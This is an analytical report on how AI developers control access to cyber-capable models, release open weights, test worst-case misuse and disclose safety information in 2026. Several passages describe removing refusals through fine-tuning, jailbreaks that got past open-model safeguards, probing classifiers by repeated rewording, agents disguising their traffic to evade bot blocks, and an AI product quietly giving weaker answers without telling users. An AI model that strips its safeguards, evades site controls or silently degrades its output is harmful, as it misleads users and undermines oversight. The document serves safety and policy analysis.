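In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Competition between security companies used to depend mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also depends on access to models. Axios also pointed out that selective access lets the two developers limit dangerous capabilities while making money from them.

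OpenAI had anticipated this criticism in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which called it neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company promised clear, objective criteria and wanted to automate the checks over time, so that access would depend less on personal judgement.

OpenAI only partly keeps that promise in its present rules. An identity check is fairly objective, but OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider field of cybersecurity, which is a matter of opinion and is likely to favour well-known organisations. If it rejects an individual, its support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. Automating the decision prevents favouritism by a reviewer, but may leave wrongly rejected applicants with nobody to appeal to.

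Anthropic's list of acceptable evidence is easier to check, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. But meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic needs to withdraw access quickly when an attacker controls an account, but a mistaken withdrawal could stop a small testing firm from working for a week.

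Both developers sell security products, so they are setting conditions for firms that may compete with them. I've found no reason to think that either has rejected an applicant to hold back a competitor, but an independent appeals process would make that suspicion easier to dismiss. Leaving every decision to a government would create different problems, as the suspension of Fable 5 for foreign nationals showed.

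### Approvals, revocations and abuse

Neither company appears to have published its approval rate, how many members it has removed for misuse, or how many attacks verified users have carried out. OpenAI's figures of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams describe the size of its planned expansion in April, not the number of applicants.

The clearest evidence about revocations concerns access lost by mistake. In August, three people wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, that their access had disappeared without warning. One had been using it for more than a month. Support staff confirmed a technical fault and told this user to verify again, but the system then marked the account ineligible without giving a specific reason.

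OpenAI has since acknowledged that it corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It apologised and invited them to reapply under its current requirements, without guaranteeing approval. It hasn't explained the fault, so it is unclear whether the system had approved people who should have failed, some of whom may have had reduced safeguards for weeks, or whether OpenAI removed access from legitimate defenders.

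 Figures on how many of the affected users passed the second check would help outsiders tell which of these happened.

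## Open-weight models: release when access cannot be withdrawn

Verification programmes depend on the developer running the model, because this lets it reject applicants and close accounts. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up both powers. Anyone can copy the weights, train the model to stop refusing requests, and share the result. The developer also can't keep a classifier running in front of the model or see what people ask it. If someone discovers a dangerous use a month later, the developer can take down its own download page but not the copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls this the irreversibility dilemma. The developer has to foresee misuse before release, including misuse with tools and training methods that don't exist yet.

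### Why developers publish weights

Open weights have several advantages. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own servers, so patient records never leave the building. It can also adapt the model to its work, and it pays only for computing. AISI lists these benefits and adds that nobody can change or withdraw a model that a user has downloaded. Customers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in the summer of 2026 would have valued that. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

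Open-weight models also help defenders, especially those who can't get through a verification programme. Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's escaped models broke into, used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### OpenAI plays the attacker

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Both can use tools such as a web browser, so they can power an agent. Developers of open models had usually tested how often the model refused harmful requests. That reveals little about a model whose refusals an attacker can remove, so OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for harmful tasks itself, to see how dangerous somebody else could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier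 Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this malicious fine-tuning. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model.)

They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, relevant training data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI then used its own best training methods on the attacker's behalf:

1. **Removing refusals.** The team rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did as well as before on general science questions.
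2. **Biology.** The model practised using a web browser and trained on biology questions, some from OpenAI's private collections. Because it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the team had another model, o3, insert errors into real protocols for it to find.
3. **Hacking.** The model practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden text. It had a terminal with standard security tools and a browser, but the team blocked websites that contained the solutions.

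For comparison, the team tested o3 as the closed model, with its refusals removed for the biology tests. It also tested three Chinese open-weight models in biology: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge about biological threats | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
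| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Written answers on the stages of creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
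| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

Malicious training helped much more in biology than in hacking. Much of the biology gain came from removing refusals and adding the browser, and neither helped with hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tests, and the browser produced useful information only 4% of the time. The model failed mostly for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a good approach too early.

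### The decision and its weaknesses

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company considered before releasing the weights. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach OpenAI's "High" level in biology or hacking. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach that level, even when fine-tuned with OpenAI's own training methods. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well.

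This was a much better test than counting refusals, and the comparison with other open models was cautious in one respect. OpenAI trained gpt-oss for malicious use and gave it a browser but left the other models mostly unchanged, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But that comparison covered only biology. In hacking, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3 alone, so they did not measure how much it would add to what attackers could already download. CAISI later tested the released gpt-oss and DeepSeek R1-0528 on two hacking benchmarks. gpt-oss scored 49.5 to DeepSeek's 35.5 on Cybench, and 42.2 to 36.0 on CVE-Bench. The added capability may therefore have been larger in hacking than in biology, though this doesn't make the release a mistake, since all these models were weak at hacking by the standards of 2026.

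The answer to the first question depends on where OpenAI set the threshold for High. It had judged o3 to be below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. A month earlier, OpenAI had rated ChatGPT agent High as a precaution. ChatGPT agent was the more capable system, so both ratings may be right. But an uncertain result is more worrying for gpt-oss, because nobody can recall it, whereas OpenAI could have switched off ChatGPT agent at any time.

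Wallace and colleagues concede that a real attacker might get more out of the model. Their training data was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their agent used simple tools, though other researchers had shown that dividing work among several agents can improve results. They also did not try adding back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Finally, they warn that judging each release by its marginal risk can let risk build up gradually over many releases.

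An attacker who has the weights also has time to make repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. That many attempts on a live network would probably expose an intruder, but someone searching open-source code for vulnerabilities on a private computer can make them without that risk. They can also try again with the same weights whenever better agent software appears.

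According to CAISI, gpt-oss had more than 20 times as many first-month downloads as Kimi K2 Thinking, a later Chinese model. OpenAI cannot know how many of the people who downloaded gpt-oss misused it, so its judgement in releasing the model is still hard to check.

### How developers and governments tested the models of 2026

The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, chiefly Z.ai and Moonshot AI, and much of the public evidence about their risks comes from the British and American governments. Their results have mostly appeared after the weights:

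| Model | Weights public | Government results published | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 16 June | 8 July | About as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Planned for 27 July | 23 July | Completed a 32-step simulated network attack in one of ten attempts |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 28 August | 17 September | The most capable open-weight model for hacking |
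| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | November | 8 December | About as good as Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on simulated networks |

Z.ai published no hacking or safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2. CAISI found that the model refused most of the openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved writing exploits step by step.

The joint test of Kimi K3 shows what an assessment can offer when it is published before the model's weights. Moonshot put the model online on 16 July and announced that the weights would follow. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting exploits or attacks, but that it was well behind the leading American models. On ExploitBench it never managed to run its own code, which the best models did in about 20 of the 41 tests. The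 report came four days before the planned release of the weights, which gave defenders little time to act on it.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and more than doubled on tests of exploitation. Axios adds that Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, so Z.ai presumably expected some gain, but not one this large.

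GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the whole improvement came from later training. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore had the same starting point, though few people have Z.ai's data, skill and computing power. A year earlier, OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss for hacking had achieved almost nothing. A developer that concluded from that result that fine-tuning adds little would have badly underestimated how much others could improve GLM-5.2.

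The published government tests of these models don't measure this either. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place and calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models it compared in July. No developer of the four models in the table appears to have published a worst-case test like OpenAI's.

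### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI estimated in July that open models lag by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the gap for GLM-5.3 at the upper end of the newer range. Epoch AI estimates that the gap in general capability has averaged four months since January 2026, so open models may lag slightly more in hacking than in other work.

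GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview on some tests, though the test conditions may have differed. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and completed 130 tasks on ExploitGym, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Mythos Preview had scored 57.2% on ExploitBench in CAISI's testing and had completed 157 ExploitGym tasks. By August, however, Anthropic had Mythos 5, which scored 78.0% on ExploitBench and completed 247 ExploitGym tasks.

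In December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be due to chance. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models had already completed. As in AISI's earlier tests, nobody was defending the networks.

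Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any requests, and AISI did not have to jailbreak or modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42. To an attacker with thousands of targets, cost may matter as much as the model's skill. In July, AISI estimated that a long attempt on a simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

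In biology, there is too little evidence for a comparable estimate in months. The SecureBio results suggest that in August 2025 a fine-tuned open model could match o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released in April. For 2026, CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, and a model that readily gives wrong instructions may be less useful to an attacker than one that sometimes refuses but otherwise gives correct instructions. Governments publish much more detail about their hacking tests than their biology tests, perhaps because publishing biology tests is itself risky.

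### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer can leave dangerous documents out of the training data so that the model never learns what they contain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this as the safeguard currently hardest to remove after release. A little training can reverse a model's refusals, but to restore missing knowledge, an attacker has to find the material and train the model on it.

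*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested fairly small models trained from scratch on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such material, and filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it. An agent with a web browser can find such information by itself, so filtering protects less when the model powers an agent.

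OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. The company filtered out hazardous biological material and also roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets, and found that both did about equally well in biology. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because half a dataset still leaves plenty to learn from. But it suggests that a developer has to remove nearly everything on a dangerous subject, which would also make the model less useful to honest virologists.

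*ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biology agents, suggests that developers should suppress an agent's ability to evade the screening of DNA orders for all users, but could offer skills such as operating laboratory robots to verified researchers. An open-weight developer can't limit a skill to verified researchers, so it has to either train the skill into the model for everyone or leave it out.

Filtering training data is a poor defence against hacking, because an agent with a general understanding of programs can work out attacks it has never read about. A developer that removed everything useful to a hacker would also remove much of what makes the model a good programmer.

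### Smaller models, delays and warnings

Developers can also publish only a weaker model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai offered a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with few licence restrictions, but it also published the full model's weights. A weaker model adds less risk at first, but it is cheaper to run, and size is becoming a less reliable way to judge how dangerous a model is. Wallace and colleagues expected in 2025 that even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's High level.

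Z.ai's main precaution with GLM-5.3 was a two-week delay, during which selected security partners tested the model. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It screened requests and monitored the model's work as well, but these two measures protect only Z.ai's own service.

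GLM-5.3's trained refusals were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in this result, but AISI and CAISI found similarly weak safeguards in other open models. Even if the refusals had been stronger, attackers could have removed them with some retraining.

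The licence isn't much of an obstacle either. It requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Criminals ignore licences, and almost every legitimate company has revenue below that threshold.

The two-week delay would have been more useful if defenders could have fixed their software in that time. Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects, an approach similar to Anthropic's in Project Glasswing. Two weeks is long enough to test a model and warn people about it, but Glasswing had shown that volunteers need far longer to repair thousands of flaws. If Z.ai had reported the flaws in August and released the weights the following spring, defenders would have gained much more, but Z.ai would probably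 have lost its lead among open models.

### OpenClaw and the software around the model

A model needs other software to act as an agent, and that software can spread as freely as open weights. OpenClaw, an open-source program by Peter Steinberger, became very popular in early 2026. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, and can browse the web, edit files and run commands. The user can choose a hosted model or an open-weight one that runs on the same machine.

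Most OpenClaw users want help with email and errands. But anyone can change the code, including any step that requires permission before a risky action. If the program also runs an open-weight model, no company can intervene. As with Artex, withdrawing the code would not remove existing copies.

This software also makes worst-case tests outdated. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with a basic browser and terminal. If someone later publishes a program that manages an agent's time and stops it from giving up too early, every existing copy of the weights could immediately become more capable.

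### Do access controls still matter once open models catch up?

Two months before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argued that such restrictions would fail. The argument starts from the scarcity and cost of skilled hackers, which have led criminals either to concentrate on a few valuable targets or to use the same crude attack on everybody. An agent can tailor attacks to thousands of small targets, and the criminal makes money even if most of the attacks fail.

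They then argue that each common safeguard works only under conditions an attacker can escape. Attackers can retrain a model to remove its refusals, and they can avoid output filters by running it on their own computers. Access controls work only until somebody leaks the model, rebuilds it or publishes an equivalent. They conclude that defenders should build hacking agents themselves, run them on closed and closely monitored test networks, and use what they learn to produce patches and agents that can only defend.

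Much of this has held up. In the autumn of 2026, attackers did turn to cheap open models. Zhuo and colleagues listed 28.9% as the best published result on CyberGym. Six months after they wrote, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%.

But Zhuo and colleagues' own plan includes access controls. They want to sort hacking agents into tiers by ability and keep the strongest inside the test networks. That makes sense only if keeping a capability from attackers for a while is worthwhile. It also requires the networks to be closed, which OpenAI's test environment in July was not. Their case against relying on access controls as the main defence is good, but their case against using them to gain time is weaker.

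As with Glasswing, the value of that time depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose a new closed model can break into a million old office routers, and an open model can do the same five months later. If the manufacturer uses the closed model to find the flaw and owners install the fix on 800,000 routers in time, the open release endangers 200,000 routers instead of a million. If nobody issues a fix, all one million are still vulnerable, and the restriction has only postponed the attacks.

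*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that the gap between release dates doesn't show how long any particular attacker has to wait. A government may train its own model or steal one, so a restriction might hardly delay it. A petty criminal may wait longer than five months, until someone packages the open model in an easy-to-use program. The restriction also delays honest people, such as a hospital's security team without access to the closed model. The paper therefore asks anyone who defends a restriction or an open release to name the groups it affects, what each could use instead, and which protections will be ready by when.

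According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that in 2027 open-weight models will match the abilities of today's best closed models. Those closed models include the two from OpenAI that completed AISI's hardest network.

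## What agent developers disclose and what they hold back

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can test it for as long as they like. Outsiders can test a hosted agent too, but they usually can't run it without its safeguards or see how often people misuse it. They depend on the developer for this information, and most agent developers publish little about safety.

### Public information about 30 agents

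Staufer and colleagues recorded what the public could find out, as of 31 December 2025, about the 30 agents in their index. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, including the model it uses, how a user can stop it and who has tested it. They relied on websites, documentation, papers and demos, and did no testing themselves. The developers then had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments.

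Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries for the 30 agents. No public information was found for 135 of these, or 56%. Of the other 1,110 entries, only 92 were empty. Developers were evidently much more willing to describe their products than the risks. Companies that sell tools for building business agents left the largest share of safety entries empty (66%), compared with 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields.

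| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The developer published a safety evaluation of the agent itself | 4 |
| The developer published capability benchmark results | 9 |
| The authors found documented testing by outsiders | 3 |
| The authors found no default practice of disclosing that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| The developer publishes stable identifiers that websites can check | 7 |
| The agent's traffic imitates an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
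| The agent signs its requests | 1 |

Only four agents had their own safety evaluations: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other developers at best pointed to tests of the underlying model, which are little help in predicting what it will do with tools.

An empty field means only that the authors found nothing public, and the developer may still have tested its agent. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the methods nor the results. Business platforms tend to cite security certificates, which show how a company protects data but not whether its agent would help a fraudster.

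A company choosing an agent could learn a lot from the name of an outside tester or an overall refusal rate, and these details are almost useless to a criminal. Fear of helping attackers therefore can't explain most of these gaps.

The index covers widely used general-purpose agents, so it leaves out specialised agents and those that AI companies use only internally. The authors read documents in English and Mandarin and may have missed some in other languages.

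It is also nearly a year old. OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent, and OpenClaw became popular only after the cut-off. The leading developers now publish more about agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for instance, has separate sections on malicious use of Claude Code, malicious computer use and influence campaigns run by agents. A buyer can't learn much from it about another company's agent that runs on Claude, since that company chooses its own tools and permissions.

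### How an agent can identify itself to a website

Websites have long managed automated visitors with two weak methods. A program can name itself in its user-agent string, a line of text it sends with each request, but any other program can send the same line. A site can also list pages that bots should leave alone in a file called robots.txt, but bots can ignore it.

A signed request is much harder to fake:

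1. The developer creates two matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other.
2. Whenever the agent requests a page, its software uses the secret key to compute a signature for that request.
3. The website checks the signature with the published key. The check fails if somebody without the secret key made the request.

ChatGPT agent was the only one of the 30 that did this, and OpenAI's newer cloud browser does it too.

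Signatures help a website deal with some kinds of misuse. If a shop receives 5,000 signed login attempts in an hour, it can block them and complain to OpenAI, which can look for the account responsible. Signatures also prevent a scammer from passing off his own bot as OpenAI's agent to get into a site that lets that agent through. They can help establish afterwards what an agent did.

But a signature of this kind identifies the developer's agent, not the person using it. If a thief gives the agent stolen passwords, its requests carry the same valid signature as they would for an honest customer. Attackers who run their own agents can leave the signature off, and a site can't treat every unsigned request as suspicious because ordinary browsers don't sign theirs. Signing therefore works best for agents whose developers are already trying to prevent misuse.

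Some developers don't want their agents to be recognisable. Perplexity, whose Comet browser carries out tasks for its users, argues that AI assistants work "just like a human assistant" when they fetch a page for a user, so robots.txt shouldn't apply to them. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, reported that Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers to get around sites' blocks. Amazon threatened to sue because Comet did not identify itself as an agent, and later did. Browser Use advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems.

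Perplexity is partly right, because a site that can recognise agents can also block them for selfish reasons. A shop might block an agent that compares its prices with a competitor's. But that is a reason to limit what sites may do to agents that identify themselves. When honest agents disguise themselves, they look like the bots that click farms and spammers use, which gives sites more reason to block all agents.

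People who talk to an agent may also want to be told that it is an AI. Business platforms generally leave that notice to their customers. A customer who uses an agent to deceive people will omit it, so the notice would help against fraud only if the platform added it automatically.

### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's June 2026 launch post for Fable 5 named only the three subjects on which requests would be openly passed to a weaker model. The 319-page system card included a fourth, frontier language model development. On that subject, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well, and users would not be told.

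Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserves the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. The limits it described covered work such as building the systems that train large models and designing AI chips. Anthropic gave three examples of how it might weaken the answers: altering the prompt before the model read it, using "steering vectors" to push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or adjusting the model with a small amount of extra training. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

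Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the prohibition would not stop customers who were willing to break it.

Protests began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The next day Anthropic announced that it would make the limits visible. Opus 4.8 would now handle these requests and the user would see a notice, as with requests about hacking and biology. Programs that call the model directly would receive a reason for the refusal.

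Anthropic apologised for hiding the limits but kept them. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also cited national security, since it didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their chips.

#### The case for secrecy

People who want to get around a safeguard can learn from its refusals. A rival developer could reword a forbidden request 200 times, note whether the warning appears each time, and learn which wordings come closer to getting through. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that AISI's automated jailbreak technique works this way. If the model gives a slightly worse answer instead of a warning, the attacker has to judge the quality of every answer, which is slow and unreliable.

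*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a related reason Anthropic gave for hiding a safeguard. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden one more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner.

This trade-off seems to have been real. After the change, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives. One commenter on the LessWrong post had already been moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper.

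It is less clear how long the secrecy would have worked. Another commenter expected China to detect the hidden limits within hours. Someone replied that an attacker who had never seen Fable 5's full-strength answers would have nothing to compare the weakened ones with. That is true, but the attacker could still compare them with answers from Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 did worse than an older model on chip design and better on everything else, a competent rival would soon get suspicious.

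#### The case against it

The limits would affect about 300 requests in a million (0.03%), but the damage extended well beyond the requests that Anthropic meant to weaken. Nobody could tell which ones were affected, so anyone who worked on related subjects had reason to doubt every answer. The LessWrong post describes conversations with many of the writer's friends in AI safety research. Almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the limits, and they were very hesitant to use Fable 5 at all.

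Hidden mistakes are also hard to correct because users can't report a false positive they don't know about. Complaints about visible blocks have helped Anthropic make its classifiers more precise. Anthropic could also have widened the limits later, and outsiders would have noticed at most a vague decline in quality.

The secrecy looked worse because the limits covered a subject where Anthropic had a commercial interest in holding back its rivals. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the measure had far more to do with Anthropic's competitive position than with safety. He asked why the company hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for other subjects. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolistic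 behaviour.

Hidden limits may resist jailbreaks better, yet Anthropic didn't use them against hackers, who are arguably more dangerous than rival developers. This puzzled the LessWrong author. One good reason not to use them is that they could mislead honest users. If a hospital administrator asked Fable 5 to check some software and got a deliberately incomplete list of flaws, she might conclude that the software was safe, whereas after a visible refusal she would at least turn to another tool.

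Anthropic was right to drop the hidden limits, because users need to know when a classifier has changed the answer they get. A developer can still reasonably keep secret how its classifier recognises a forbidden request, since an honest user doesn't need that information.

The company deserves some credit for mentioning the limits in the system card, since users might otherwise never have found out. Other developers may have learned from the outcry not to disclose such measures. A commenter on the LessWrong post thought hiding them would be a mistake, because a company's reputation would suffer far more if a whistleblower revealed them than if the company admitted to them.

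### Hashes of flaws that nobody has fixed yet

A developer can sometimes hold back dangerous details and still commit to a claim that outsiders can check later. Anthropic did this in April 2026 for many of the unpatched flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found. It published a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of the details and promised to reveal them once a fix was in place.

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always produces the same string, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can work out the document from the string or write a second document that matches it. The method has four steps:

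1. The developer writes a report on the flaw and computes its hash.
2. It publishes the hash and sends the report privately to the people who maintain the software.
3. Once they have fixed the flaw, it publishes the report.
4. Anyone can compute the hash of the published report and check that it matches the earlier one.

A match proves that the report existed when the developer published the hash and that nobody has altered it since. This prevents a company that reads about somebody else's discovery from claiming to have known about it for months.

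The hash doesn't prove that the flaw was serious, or even real. A company could publish 100 hashes, reveal the 20 reports that turned out to be impressive and say nothing about the other 80, so outsiders should keep count of the reports it never reveals. Outsiders can also wait a long time for the proof, because a responsible developer doesn't reveal a report until the flaw is fixed, and open-source maintainers have a large backlog.

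### The cryptography statement of 5 December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI revealed much less about their latest discoveries. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government about the discoveries and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

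The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations can't fix them by correcting a line of code. OpenAI and Anthropic recommend switching to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that are designed to withstand quantum computers and use different mathematics without these weaknesses. Both companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took this as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe is imminent.

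Withholding the method does less harm here than it would with an ordinary software flaw, which a maintainer has to understand to fix. An organisation can adopt the post-quantum standards without knowing how anyone might break the old ones, but without the method it can't tell which of its systems to replace first.

The announcement may also encourage others to look for the same weaknesses. The companies evidently think others would look anyway. They note that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

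The public has only indirect evidence of how serious the weaknesses are. The US government referred to the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December, so the claim doesn't rest only on the companies' word. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that both companies have brought forward their own switch to new security, which had been several years away, and they are unlikely to have done so over a trivial result.

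Anthropic was much more open about earlier discoveries. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

Some of those results are easier for outsiders to check than others. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so Anthropic could share the code and let anyone confirm that it recovers keys and signs messages. The AES attack is a subtler speed-up and harder to confirm. A computer-checkable proof can help, but an expert still has to check that the theorem it proves is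 the right one.

Anthropic and OpenAI could offer some evidence about the December findings without publishing the attacks. If an attack is practical, an independent cryptographer could create a new key and challenge the companies to forge a signature with it. A forged signature would show that the attack works without showing how, although it would reveal which algorithm is weak. This test wouldn't work if the attack is still too slow to carry out, which may be why the companies see no immediate threat.

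The companies could also have published hashes of their research papers. The hashes would have revealed nothing about the methods or the earlier dates of discovery, but would have let the companies prove later what they knew on 5 December. The statement contains no hashes, though it is hard to see what harm publishing them would have done.

### What outside evaluators can add

Some evidence is too sensitive to publish even in part, but a developer can show it to people it trusts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this sensitivity as the reason for letting outsiders examine confidential information and publish their conclusions. In October, the company began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members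 and that Anthropic can't veto its findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture.

METR had deeper access for earlier reviews. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from its public risk report of February 2026. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the updated review.

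METR also examined a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had much less evidence for such a disagreement.

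How much an evaluator may publish depends on its agreement with the developer. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June with access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without the usual restrictions. But it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Readers can't tell what such a post would have contained if approval hadn't been required.

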